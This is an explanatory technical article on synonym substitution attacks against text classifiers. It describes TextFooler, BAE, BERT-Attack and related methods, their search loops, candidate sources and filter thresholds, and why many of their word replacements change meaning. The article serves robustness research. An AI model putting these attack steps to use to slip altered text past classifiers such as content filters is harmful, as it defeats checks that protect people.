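# Invalid word replacements in synonym substitution attacks on text classifiers

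## What is a synonym substitution attack, and when is a replacement word invalid?

A synonym substitution attack tests a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories such as positive and negative reviews. The attack replaces words in a text with supposed synonyms until the classifier, called the victim model, changes a correct prediction. True synonyms preserve the text's meaning, so the correct category stays the same and the changed prediction is an error. If a replacement word means something else, the changed prediction may not be an error, because the text may now belong in another category or make no sense.

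Alzantot and colleagues described an early synonym substitution attack, the Genetic Attack, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Most of the well-known attacks followed in 2019 and 2020, and researchers still propose new ones. For example, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, which also uses a genetic search.

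TextFooler, an attack from 2019, changed a news classifier's prediction by replacing ten words in a 25-word item about pensions at the company Turner Newall. The original item says that unions are disappointed after talks with "stricken parent firm Federal Mogul". After the attack, the talks became "chatter with bereaved parenting corporations Canada Mogul". The classifier sorts news into world, sports, business and science or technology. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) prints this example because it is TextFooler's first success in a public collection. The paper shows the first and last successes of four attacks, a selection rule meant to avoid accusations of picking bad cases.

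Almost every swap changes the meaning or breaks the grammar. "Stricken" became "bereaved", which suits a grieving person, but the item is about a firm in trouble. "Unions" became "Syndicates", which are a different kind of organisation. "Representing" became "portrayal", which has the sense of depicting something and is a noun where the sentence needs a verb. "Workers" became singular, "firm" became the plural "corporations", and "parent" became "parenting". "Federal" is half of a company's name and has no synonym in that position, yet it became "Canada", and the N in the initials "T N" became "percent". The first "talks" became "debate", which is perhaps tolerable, but the second became "chatter", which makes a negotiation sound idle.

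BAE, an attack from 2020, succeeded on the same item with only two swaps. It changed "N" to "pl" and "Newall" to "network". Both swaps altered company names, and neither replacement is a synonym.

### The attack loop

Most of these attacks treat the classifier as a black box. The attacker can submit texts and read the probability of each category, but cannot look inside the model. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical attack, TextFooler, as follows.

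1. Rank the words by importance. The attack deletes each word *w* from the text *X* in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct category *Y* drops: importance(*w*) = P(*Y*, given *X*) − P(*Y*, given *X* without *w*). If the deletion alone changes the prediction to another category, the score also includes that category's gain in probability. Stop words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking.
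2. Build a candidate set for the most important word. TextFooler takes up to 50 candidates.
3. Put each candidate into the text and apply the filters, which are automatic tests of similarity and grammar.
4. Submit the surviving versions to the victim model. If any of them changes the prediction, keep the one most similar to the original text and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct category most, and go on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if the ranking runs out.

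Step 5 explains why the Turner Newall item contains so many errors. If a swap weakens the correct prediction without changing it, the attack keeps that swap and makes another. Jin and colleagues report that when TextFooler attacked BERT on the same kind of news items, it replaced 22% of the words on average and submitted 357 versions of each text.

Other attacks vary these steps. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) measures each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder, whereas TextFooler deletes it. The Genetic Attack keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best of them, rather than following a fixed ranking of words. The version listed in *TextAttack* (2020), a paper on an open-source toolkit that reimplements published attacks, uses 60 texts and at most 20 rounds. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues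 (2020) ran both the genetic search and TextFooler's search under TextFooler's filters on sentences from film reviews. The genetic search used about 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler's.

### Where candidates and filters come from

WordNet is an English database that lists each word's senses and a set of synonyms for each sense. PWWS, an attack that Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes candidate replacements from all of a word's synonym sets, regardless of which sense the text uses. In one text from Chiang and Lee's sample, about the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage", a synonym for a different sense of the word, in a sentence about a scientist analysing his blood.

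A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that an algorithm derives from the words that occur near a given word in a large body of text. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. The usual score of likeness between two vectors *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. TextFooler and the Genetic Attack look for nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, which Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted in 2016 to move listed synonyms closer together and listed antonyms further apart.

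BERT is a language model trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Further training on labelled texts turns it into a classifier, which is the usual victim model in this literature; the common "base" version has 110 million parameters. Without that further training, BERT can propose candidate replacement words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the original word and takes BERT's top predictions for the gap (masked prediction), whereas Li and colleagues leave the word visible and take the top predictions at its position (reconstruction).

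Sentence encoders filter candidate replacements. An encoder turns each text into a single vector, and a candidate is rejected if the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts falls below a threshold. Most of the attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). According to Chiang and Lee, TextFooler and BAE encode only a window of seven words on either side of the swap, while BERT-Attack encodes the whole text.

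### Success and validity

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, define the standard measure of an attack:

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

Attacks are attempted only on texts that the victim model already classifies correctly. In the collection that Chiang and Lee used, TextFooler succeeded on 5,885 texts from the test set of AG-News, a dataset of short news texts. Its success rate was 81.39%, which implies about 7,230 attempts on the 7,600 texts in the test set. Some papers instead report the classifier's accuracy after the attack, from which the success rate can be calculated as 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before). For example, Jin and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. This gives a success rate of 86.6%, the same figure that Morris and colleagues report.

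An attack counts as successful if the altered text passes the attack's own filters and changes the classifier's prediction, as the Turner Newall item does. A successful attack may still be an unfair test of the classifier. Morris and colleagues proposed four requirements for judging whether the text is a fair test, which they illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

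- **Meaning.** The altered text should mean the same as the original. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" does not.
- **Grammar.** The change should add no grammatical error, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- **Overlap.** The two texts should share most of their characters. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" strays too far, even if a patient reader can decode it.
- **Non-suspicion.** A reader should not suspect that somebody altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but the earliest record of "gonna" dates from 1806.

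Morris and colleagues do not require all four in every setting. People who download a pirated document know that somebody has tampered with it and may not mind if they can still read it. How suspicious a sentence looks also depends on where it appears, since phrasing that seems normal in a small child's homework can look odd in an academic paper.

A replacement is invalid when it changes the meaning of the text or adds a grammatical error. Overlap and non-suspicion are less useful for identifying invalid replacements, since swapping a few words leaves most of the characters in place, and suspicion varies with the reader. Replacing "workers" with "worker" is invalid if it adds a grammatical error, even though the meaning barely changes. Replacing "Federal" with "Canada" changes the meaning, so it is also invalid, though a grammar checker might well accept it. Cases like replacing "talks" with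 "debate" are debatable, so studies of validity either ask human readers or use a dictionary such as WordNet in their place.

Jin and colleagues, who designed one of the attacks, require that people classify the altered text as before, that it have the same meaning as the source, and that it look natural and grammatical. This is stricter than requiring only that the category stay the same, since a reader would probably still file the mangled Turner Newall item under business. Morris and colleagues point out that a replacement can also keep the meaning but change the category, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that separates modern English from early modern English.

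### The main attacks and their settings

Later papers often run these attacks through the TextAttack toolkit, and the settings they report do not always match the original publications. The discrepancies are best documented for TextFooler. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the lowest cosine similarity between a word and its replacement, but a comment in TextAttack's source code puts the value in the released program at 0.5, which raises the largest allowed angle from about 46 degrees to 60. According to the same comment, the program was also meant to divide the angle between two sentence vectors by π but did not. A sentence threshold of 0.5 therefore limits the angle to 0.5 radians, a cosine similarity of at least 0.878. With the division, it would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees, so the mistake made the filter stricter. In TextAttack's version, TextFooler's part-of-speech filter also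 lets nouns and verbs replace each other, so "portrayal" can replace "representing".

Garg and Ramakrishnan state a sentence threshold of 0.8 for BAE, but Hauser and colleagues give it as 0.936, as do Chiang and Lee. Li and colleagues mention a sentence threshold for BERT-Attack without giving its value, and they treat the number of candidates, *k*, as adjustable. Both later papers give *k* as 48, but Hauser and colleagues give the threshold as 0.2, while Chiang and Lee say that it varies by dataset and is at most 0.7. Chiang and Lee also swap the two BERT methods, listing BERT-Attack under masked prediction and BAE under reconstruction.

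The similarity threshold can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. When Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT on AG-News, BERT-Attack succeeded in 79% of attempts and BAE in 14%. They identify BAE's much higher threshold for sentence similarity as the main difference between the two otherwise similar attacks.

*TextAttack* defines the Genetic Attack's word filter as a distance of at most 0.5, while Morris and colleagues give it as a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The two are equivalent if 0.5 is the squared distance between unit vectors, which equals 2 − 2cos(*u*, *v*). The settings for PWWS and for A2T, an attack Yoo and Qi published in 2021, come from Chiang and Lee. Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted to produce better replacements than TextFooler by adopting stricter filters, including the grammar checker LanguageTool.

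| Attack | Candidate source | *k* | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic Attack (2018) | Counter-fitted vectors | 8 | Word similarity at least 0.75; a language model keeps the best 4 candidates; at most 20% of words replaced |
| PWWS (2019) | WordNet, all senses of the word | No fixed number | None |
| TextFooler (2019) | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | Word similarity at least 0.7 (paper) or 0.5 (code); sentence similarity at least 0.878 (code); same part of speech, with noun–verb swaps allowed in TextAttack |
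| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT, reconstruction | 48 (later papers) | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, or up to 0.7 depending on the dataset (later papers); at most 40% of words replaced (later paper); no stop words; no antonyms in sentiment tasks |
| BAE, replacement mode (2020) | BERT, masked prediction | 50 | Sentence similarity at least 0.8 (paper) or 0.936 (later papers); same part of speech |
| TFAdjusted (2020) | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | Word similarity at least 0.9; sentence similarity at least 0.98; same part of speech, with noun–verb swaps allowed; no new errors according to LanguageTool |
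| A2T (2021) | Counter-fitted vectors, or BERT in a variant | 20 | Word similarity at least 0.8; sentence similarity at least 0.9, with a different encoder (DistilBERT); same part of speech |

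## Why do nearest neighbours in counter-fitted word vectors include unrelated words?

TextFooler and several other attacks take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors. Some bad candidates are left over from the ordinary word vectors that counter-fitting adjusts, and others come from the word lists that guide the adjustment.

GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, is built from counts of which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. These include synonyms, but also many antonyms and words that share a topic. For example, "expensive" and "inexpensive" can both describe a hotel in the same sentence, and "British" and "England" both tend to appear near "parliament" and "London".

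Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, set out to correct this for dialogue systems. A program that finds restaurants should recognise "pricey" as another word for "expensive", but it will give bad answers if it treats "cheaper" the same way. They print the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, before and after counter-fitting:

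| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Mrkšić and colleagues chose these lists of nearest neighbours to illustrate the improvement from counter-fitting. Counter-fitting removed the antonyms, and the other compass points from the list for "east". But the lists still include "afford", a verb that cannot replace "expensive", and "London" and "BBC", which are only associated with "British".

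### The counter-fitting objective

Counter-fitting moves the vectors so as to reduce a total cost. The cost depends on the distance between two vectors, d(*u*, *w*) = 1 − cos(*u*, *w*), which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It also uses the function τ(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which turns negative values into zero, so that a pair costs nothing once it is far enough apart or close enough together. A prime (′) marks a vector after the adjustment. The cost has three parts:

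- The antonym term adds τ(δ − d(*u*′, *w*′)) for every listed pair of antonyms. The margin δ is 1, so a pair of antonyms costs something until the two vectors are at right angles.
- The synonym term adds τ(d(*u*′, *w*′) − γ) for every listed pair of synonyms. The margin γ is 0, so synonyms cost something until they point in exactly the same direction.
- The preservation term adds τ(d(*u*′, *w*′) − d(*u*, *w*)) for every pair of words that lay within a distance of 0.2 in the original space, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It costs something when old neighbours drift apart.

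Each term can have its own weight, but Mrkšić and colleagues weight them equally. They minimise the total by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each vector slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Twenty passes take less than two minutes on a laptop.

The synonym pairs come from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a large collection of English words and phrases with related meanings. PPDB labels how the members of each pair are related, and Mrkšić and colleagues treated "Equivalence" as synonymy and "Exclusion" as antonymy. They added antonyms from WordNet but did not use its synonyms. This gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, the most frequent in a collection of film and television subtitles. Since each pair involves two words, a word has 0.83 listed synonyms on average. If an attack takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours, nearly all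 of them must therefore be words that neither list pairs with the original.

Suppose that "expensive" has the vector *u* = (1, 0) and "inexpensive" has *w* = (0.6, 0.8), though real vectors in this literature have 300 entries. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and their distance is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The antonym term gives the pair a penalty of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The preservation term adds no penalty for separating them, because they started more than 0.2 apart.

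With δ at 1, the charge equals the cosine similarity whenever that is positive, so gradient descent has to lower the cosine. For vectors of length 1, the cosine rises fastest when *u* moves along *w* − 0.6*u* = (0, 0.8) and *w* moves along *u* − 0.6*w* = (0.64, −0.48). Gradient descent moves them the opposite way. A step size of 0.25, large enough to make the change visible, gives:

*u*′ = (1, 0) − 0.25 × (0, 0.8) = (1, −0.2)

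*w*′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.25 × (0.64, −0.48) = (0.44, 0.92)

cos(*u*′, *w*′) = (0.44 − 0.184) / 1.04 ≈ 0.246

The angle between the two word vectors has grown from 53 to 76 degrees, and the penalty has fallen from 0.6 to 0.246. Another step of the same size takes the angle past 90 degrees, where the penalty is zero and the antonym term no longer affects the pair.

### Words on no list

Some words appear on neither list but started within 0.2 of "expensive". If "expensive" moves away from such a word, the preservation term penalises the added distance and pulls the two back together, whether the word is a near-synonym or just common in the same kind of sentence. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), a later paper that builds on the method, likewise describes counter-fitting as moving the listed pairs without regard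 to other words and relying on the preservation term to move nearby words with them.

Sometimes this indirect movement helps. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 word pairs whose similarity the original vectors had badly misjudged. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them, including five that were not in the synonym or antonym lists. Two of those five were "cat" and "lion", which had been too far apart, and "happiness" and "luck", which had been too close.

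No term in the counter-fitting objective function directly separates two words that are listed as neither synonyms nor antonyms. If they were close in the original space, the preservation term tends to keep them close. This accounts for many of the swaps in the attacked news items that Chiang and Lee print. TextFooler replaced "Singapore" with "Malaysia", "arthritis" with "bursitis", "million" with "billion" and "rocket" with "bomb". Each pair shares a topic and fits similar sentences. If these pairs had been on the antonym list, counter-fitting would probably have pushed them too far apart to be candidates for each other.

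### GloVe or Paragram?

The released files show that the counter-fitted vectors used in the attacks were made from Paragram-SL999, a set of word vectors that Wieting and colleagues published in 2015. Researchers usually describe them as counter-fitted GloVe vectors, which would mean they were made from a different set. Examples include Chiang and Lee, and Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) in *SemRoDe*, a paper on defending classifiers against word substitutions.

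Mrkšić explains in the notes to the counter-fitting code that the ready-made file holds the vectors that scored 0.74 on SimLex-999, a test of word similarity, and that users can reproduce it by counter-fitting the Paragram vectors. Counter-fitted GloVe vectors scored only 0.58. TextAttack loads its vectors with a function called "counterfitted_GLOVE_embedding", but the function opens a file called "paragram.npy" in a folder called "paragramcf". A comment in TextAttack's version of TextFooler identifies the vectors as "Counter-fitted PARAGRAM-SL999". The original TextFooler program also uses a ready-made file, which almost certainly contains the same vectors, since Mrkšić mentions no other finished set in the notes. The confusion with GloVe may have started with the counter-fitting tool, which takes GloVe vectors as its default input.

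The attacks' vectors still derive from GloVe. According to *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back* (2015), Wieting and colleagues made Paragram by training 300-dimensional GloVe vectors further on PPDB. Because PPDB contains only lower-case words, they kept one GloVe vector per spelling regardless of capitals, so "Polish" and "polish" share a vector. PPDB therefore influenced the attacks' vectors twice, first in the training of Paragram and again through the synonym list used in counter-fitting.

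### The neighbours of "Private" and "Sets"

One of the news items in Chiang and Lee's sample has the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". They print 30 counter-fitted neighbours for each of the first few words that TextFooler replaced. Grouped by meaning, the neighbours of "Private" and "Sets" are:

| Word | Group | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Secrecy | Camera, Clandestine, Confidential, Confidentiality, Confidentially, Covert, Covertly, Privy, Secret, Secretive, Secretly, Secrets, Surreptitiously, Undercover |
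| Private | Special purpose | Dedicated, Especial, Hoc, Particular, Peculiar, Special, Specially |
| Private | Persons and property | Belonged, Own, Owned, Personal, Personally |
| Private | Remaining words | Deprived, Fenced, Privately, Soldier |
| Sets | Fixing and defining | Define, Defined, Defines, Defining, Determine, Determines, Determining, Establishes, Identifies, Prescribes, Provides, Stipulate, Stipulated, Stipulates |
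| Sets | Games and betting | Betting, Gamble, Gambling, Game, Games, Gaming, Jeu, Jeux, Matches, Play, Playing, Plays, Stake, Staking, Toys |
| Sets | Same verb | Set |

The neighbours of "private" do not include "public", so the vectors keep its obvious antonym at a distance. But they also do not include "commercial" or "independent", either of which might replace "private" in the headline, where it means that the team does not belong to a government. "Determines" and "Establishes" are close to the right meaning of "Sets", but half of the neighbours listed for that word have to do with games. Four words from one headline are a small sample, but Chiang and Lee found a similar pattern across thousands of attacked texts, counting about one WordNet synonym per 30 neighbours.

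Both lists mix several senses because each word has only one vector. The vector for "private" combines private conversations, private property and the army rank, and the last of these probably accounts for "Soldier". The vector for "sets" combines the verb, as in "sets a date", with chess sets and sets in tennis. The list of antonyms doesn't separate senses either. Mrkšić and colleagues counted two words as antonyms if any of their WordNet senses were opposed, so "light" is pushed away from both "dark" and "heavy", whatever it means in a given text.

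"Camera" and "Hoc" look like fragments of longer phrases. A court that sits "in camera" meets in private, and an "ad hoc" committee has a special purpose. Counter-fitting used only single words from PPDB, and the attacks also swap single words, so they can insert "Camera" without the "in" that would give it the right meaning.

Translation probably explains some of the stranger neighbours. PPDB pairs English phrases that share a translation in another language, on the assumption that they mean the same thing. This fails when the foreign word has two meanings. French *jeu* can mean "game" or a set, as in a set of keys, and *privé* can mean "private" or "deprived". Spanish *equipo* can mean "team" or "equipment", and the neighbours that Chiang and Lee list for "Team" include "Equipment", "Appliances" and "Computers". They do not trace any neighbour to its origin, so this explanation is a conjecture,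 but GloVe's co-occurrence counts alone would be unlikely to place "team" next to "appliances".

"Jeux", the plural of *jeu*, can appear because the vocabulary includes non-English words. It also includes misspellings. TextFooler's final version of the headline, "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight", contains the Spanish verb form "Lanza", meaning "launches", and the misspelling "Hummanitarian". Formento and colleagues count 65,713 words in the counter-fitted vocabulary, only 47.5% of which are in WordNet. Many of the others are presumably inflected forms, which WordNet does not list separately, along with names, foreign words and typing errors.

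### The sentence and the form of the word

The search for neighbours ignores the sentence a word appears in. A reader of the headline can tell that "Sets" has nothing to do with toys because a launch date follows it, but TextAttack's lookup function takes just a word and the number of neighbours wanted, and returns entries from a precomputed table. "Sets" therefore gets the same candidates in an item about rockets as in one about Wimbledon. Any check against the sentence has to come later, from the attack's filters.

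The lookup also returns words in the wrong grammatical form. The 30 neighbours of "Sets" are forms of only 16 words, counting "Gaming" as a form of "Game". Fourteen of the neighbours concern fixing and defining, and seven of those, such as "Defining" and "Stipulate", lack the third-person ending that the headline needs. The neighbours of "Private", an adjective in the headline, include seven adverbs and several nouns.

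Different forms of a word stay close because they appear among similar words, and the counter-fitting objective doesn't take grammar into account. Chiang and Lee found that other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than synonyms that match its sense. This is useful for a dialogue system, such as the restaurant program that Mrkšić and colleagues wanted to recognise "moderately" when its database contains "moderate". That program never had to replace one word with the other in a sentence. An attack does have to make such replacements, so a neighbour with the right meaning can still be invalid.

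### Why a good SimLex-999 score is not enough

SimLex-999 consists of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning, with instructions to disregard mere association. To test a set of vectors, researchers rank the pairs by cosine similarity and compute Spearman's rank correlation with the human ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Counter-fitting raised it from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram. Individual raters' rankings correlate with each other at 0.67 on average, and with the combined human ranking at 0.78.

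These scores are high, but they are weak evidence about the neighbours of "Sets". Antonyms account for the whole gain on Paragram. WordNet's antonyms alone raised its score from 0.69 to 0.74, while PPDB's synonyms alone lowered it slightly, to 0.68. Moving "north" away from "south" improves the ranking of word pairs but doesn't remove "Toys" from any list of neighbours. Paragram's starting score is also somewhat inflated, because Wieting and colleagues chose its training settings to maximise the correlation with SimLex-999.

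SimLex-999 tests word vectors on only 999 of the roughly 2.2 billion pairs in a vocabulary of 65,713 words. A neighbour search compares a word with every other word in the vocabulary and returns the closest, so one misplaced word is enough to put a bad candidate on the list, even if neither it nor the searched word occurs in SimLex-999. The test pairs are also dictionary forms of the same part of speech, such as "happiness" and "luck", so the score does not measure errors such as "Stipulated" and "Jeux" appearing as neighbours of "Sets".

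Even a perfect ranking would leave most of the list invalid, because the attacks take a fixed number of neighbours. If a word has three synonyms and the vectors place all three first, a list of 50 still contains 47 other words. The lookup returns 50 neighbours even for the "Federal" in "Federal Mogul", which has no synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues avoided this in their dialogue system by accepting all words within a certain distance of the original, however many there were. They tuned that distance on development data. TextFooler sets a minimum word similarity, but the released value is loose.

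Attackers could shorten the list of candidates, but fewer attacks would succeed. Formento and colleagues varied the number of candidates in TextFooler attacks on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences, replacing at most 30% of the words in each text. The attack success rate was 12% with one candidate per word, 49% with five, 61% with ten and 84% with 50. With 100 candidates it rose only to 86%.

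## Why does BERT propose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning?

BERT is trained only to predict which word filled a gap, and a word can fit the gap well without meaning the same as the original. BERT does handle word senses better than counter-fitted vectors, which give "Sets" the same neighbours in every text. Its predictions depend on the rest of the text, so an attack that takes its candidates from BERT should not propose toys and gambling in a headline about rockets. Garg and Ramakrishnan argue for BERT on these grounds. In "The restaurant service was poor", a list of synonyms may include "broke", while a model that uses the whole sentence can propose "terrible".

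### The training objective

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the positions in a text at random and usually puts a marker there in place of the word. BERT then assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. If *w* is the word that stood in the gap and *c* is the rest of the text, the cost of the prediction is

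cost = −log P(*w* | *c*)

The training loss is 0 when BERT gives the original word a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. BERT also has a second training task, deciding whether one passage follows another, but neither task involves comparing the meanings of two words.

Many words can fill the same gap. Suppose the training text contains "The food was ___" 100 times, with "good" in the gap 50 times, "bad" 30 times and "decent" 20 times. The average loss is lowest, at 1.030 (using natural logarithms), when BERT's probabilities match these shares, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If BERT instead gave "decent" 0.3 and "bad" 0.2, because "decent" is closer in meaning to "good", the average loss would rise to 1.070. Training therefore teaches BERT to rank the antonym above the near-synonym whenever the antonym is more common in that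 context.

The marker also gives BERT no information about the original word. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" become the same input once the last word is hidden, so BERT must return the same candidates for both. If "great" ranks high among them, it is a fair replacement for "good" but reverses the meaning of the second sentence. Li and colleagues give the example of "I like the cat", where "dog" is just as fluent in place of "cat".

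A longer text can narrow the choice of replacements. If the review goes on to say that the writer will certainly come back, "bad" becomes less likely. Li and colleagues therefore expect BERT's replacements to be less reasonable in very short texts. The attacks probably lose some of this benefit, though, because they start with the words whose removal most weakens the correct prediction, and the rest of the text tends not to make these words redundant.

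Antonyms are the most obvious failure, but BERT also proposes words that change a quantity or degree. In "This film offers many delights and surprises", BAE replaced "many" with "enough", which makes the praise more grudging. In another review, it changed a "great" server to a "decent" one. BERT-Attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". Different words for quantity and degree fit the same gap, and BERT isn't trained to favor the one that keeps the claim equally strong.

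### Masked prediction

BAE applies the training task directly. For each word it attacks, it does the following:

1. Put the marker in place of the word and leave the rest of the text as it is.
2. Run BERT, which computes a vector for the marked position from the words on both sides.
3. Turn that vector into a probability for each vocabulary entry and take the top 50.

BAE then filters the candidates and tests them on the victim model, much as TextFooler does. It masks the next word in the altered text, so BERT's later predictions are based partly on any earlier bad replacements. If BAE has already changed "good" to "bad" in a restaurant review, BERT is more likely to propose "rude" as a replacement for "friendly" later in the review.

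### Reconstruction

BERT-Attack leaves every word visible. It runs BERT once on the original text, which yields predictions at each position, and takes the top *k* at the position of the word it wants to replace. Li and colleagues don't hide the word because the candidates should then be closer to its meaning, and because a single run takes less computation than a new run for every hidden word. Since BERT runs only on the original text, earlier swaps do not affect later candidate lists.

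BERT can predict a word that is already in its input because of how it was trained. The marker never appears in ordinary text, so Devlin and colleagues did not use it at every selected position. In 80% of cases the program inserts the marker, in 10% it inserts a random entry from the vocabulary, and in 10% it leaves the original word in place. If the program selects "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", BERT may receive the sentence with the marker in place of "hairy", "my dog is apple", or the unchanged sentence, and the correct answer is "hairy" in each case.

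The two exceptions have opposite effects. Devlin and colleagues include unchanged words to bias BERT's representation towards the visible word, while the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the random words as noise that reduces this bias. Since nothing in the input distinguishes a random word from an original one, BERT has to weigh each visible word against its context.

A short calculation shows what this should do to the predictions. Let *v* be the visible word at a selected position and *w* a possible original. Without a marker, *v* is the original in half of the cases and a random entry in the other half. If the program draws random entries evenly from a vocabulary of 30,000, Bayes' rule gives:

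- for the visible word itself, P(*v* | *v*, *c*) is proportional to P(*v* | *c*) × (1/2 + 1/60,000)
- for any other word, P(*w* | *v*, *c*) is proportional to P(*w* | *c*) × 1/60,000

Leaving the original word visible multiplies its odds against all other words by about 30,000. If the context alone gives the word a probability of 1/4, its odds rise to about 10,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.99%. *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019) likewise reports that about 99.99% of the probability falls on the original word when it stays visible. Every candidate that an attack can use comes from the remaining 0.01%.

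In this calculation, the other words all have the same factor, 1/60,000, so a perfect predictor would rank them exactly as if the word were hidden, with "bad" still above "decent". Training gives BERT no reason to favour words that resemble the visible one, because when the visible word is wrong, it is a random vocabulary entry like "apple", which gives no information about the right answer.

In practice, BERT's candidates change when the word is visible, and many of them resemble it. This is probably because the network scores each vocabulary entry by comparing its stored vector with the vector at that position, and words with similar uses have similar stored vectors. A vector that gives "strong" a very high score therefore also tends to raise the scores of "stronger" and "strongly". Training does little to correct this, because changes within the last 0.01% of probability barely affect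 the average loss.

Reconstruction thus keeps some information about the original word, but only as a by-product. It favours other forms of the word at least as much as synonyms, and context still influences the rest of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues note that random replacements made up only 1.5% of the training tokens. They argue that BERT's predictions in such cases are spread more evenly, so words that merely fill the gap score about as well as valid substitutes. According to them, the result is an unstable mixture of variants of the original word, gap-fillers and random words.

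BERT-Attack's filters for stop words and antonyms prevent some of these replacements, but the antonym filter does not apply to news, where replacing "rise" with "fall" would leave an item in the business category but make it false. Li and colleagues also tried dropping candidates with low probabilities. This reduced the number of queries per film review from 454 to 440, while the classifier's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%. Such a cut-off removes words that fit the sentence badly, but it would keep an antonym that fits well.

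### Which attack hides the word?

The original papers show that Chiang and Lee swap the two methods. Li and colleagues state that BERT-Attack does not mask the chosen word and uses the original sequence as input. Garg and Ramakrishnan's pseudocode replaces the word with the mask token before BERT makes its prediction. The mix-up may have arisen because BERT-Attack does use the mask token earlier, when it ranks words by importance. Hauser and colleagues do not distinguish the methods and describe both as taking candidates from a BERT masked language model.

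With this correction, Chiang and Lee's counts for masked prediction apply to how BAE generates candidates, and their counts for reconstruction apply to how BERT-Attack does. They also cite BAE's altered news items as examples of reconstruction, but these items illustrate masked prediction.

It does not affect the counts. Chiang and Lee ran BERT both ways on the same words, which were those TextFooler had replaced in AG-News. Both methods produced fewer than one WordNet synonym per 30 candidates. The criticism therefore applies to both attacks, though somewhat more strongly to BAE.

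The correction also matters when comparing the two attacks, which differ in more than their sentence thresholds. Human raters in Hauser and colleagues' study scored BAE's replacements lower than BERT-Attack's, even though BAE filters sentences much more strictly. This could be because BAE hides the original word from BERT, but the study did not vary that step separately.

### Word pieces and missing words

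BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, many of which are parts of words. If a word has no entry, BERT splits it into pieces, so "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". The training program selects pieces for BERT to predict without regard to whether they belong to a longer word. BERT therefore also learns to supply endings and other fragments, which can turn up among its candidates. Chiang and Lee removed punctuation and incomplete pieces from the predictions before sorting them, so an unfiltered list would look worse than the ones they print.

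BAE replaces the word it attacks with a single mask token, so BERT can only propose replacements that are single entries in its vocabulary. This limit is a particular problem for names. In a news item about the painkillers Bextra and Celebrex, BAE changed "take Bextra or Celebrex" to "take cd or i", and later changed "painkillers Bextra and Celebrex" to "painkillers used and Celebrex". Both are brand names, so the closest replacements would be the generic names of the same drugs, valdecoxib and celecoxib. BERT could propose a generic name only if that name had its own vocabulary entry, and few drug names are common enough to have one.

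BERT-Attack can replace one multi-piece word with another. It takes the top *k* predictions for each piece and forms every combination. With *k* at 48, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. BERT-Attack then keeps the *k* combinations with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence is under BERT. Ranking by perplexity again favors fluency, and the method does not separately check that the joined pieces form an English word.

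Li and colleagues tested the attack without this step, skipping all words that BERT splits into more than one piece. This version lowered the classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the full method. Most of the attack's success therefore does not depend on rare words or on the combinations it builds for them.

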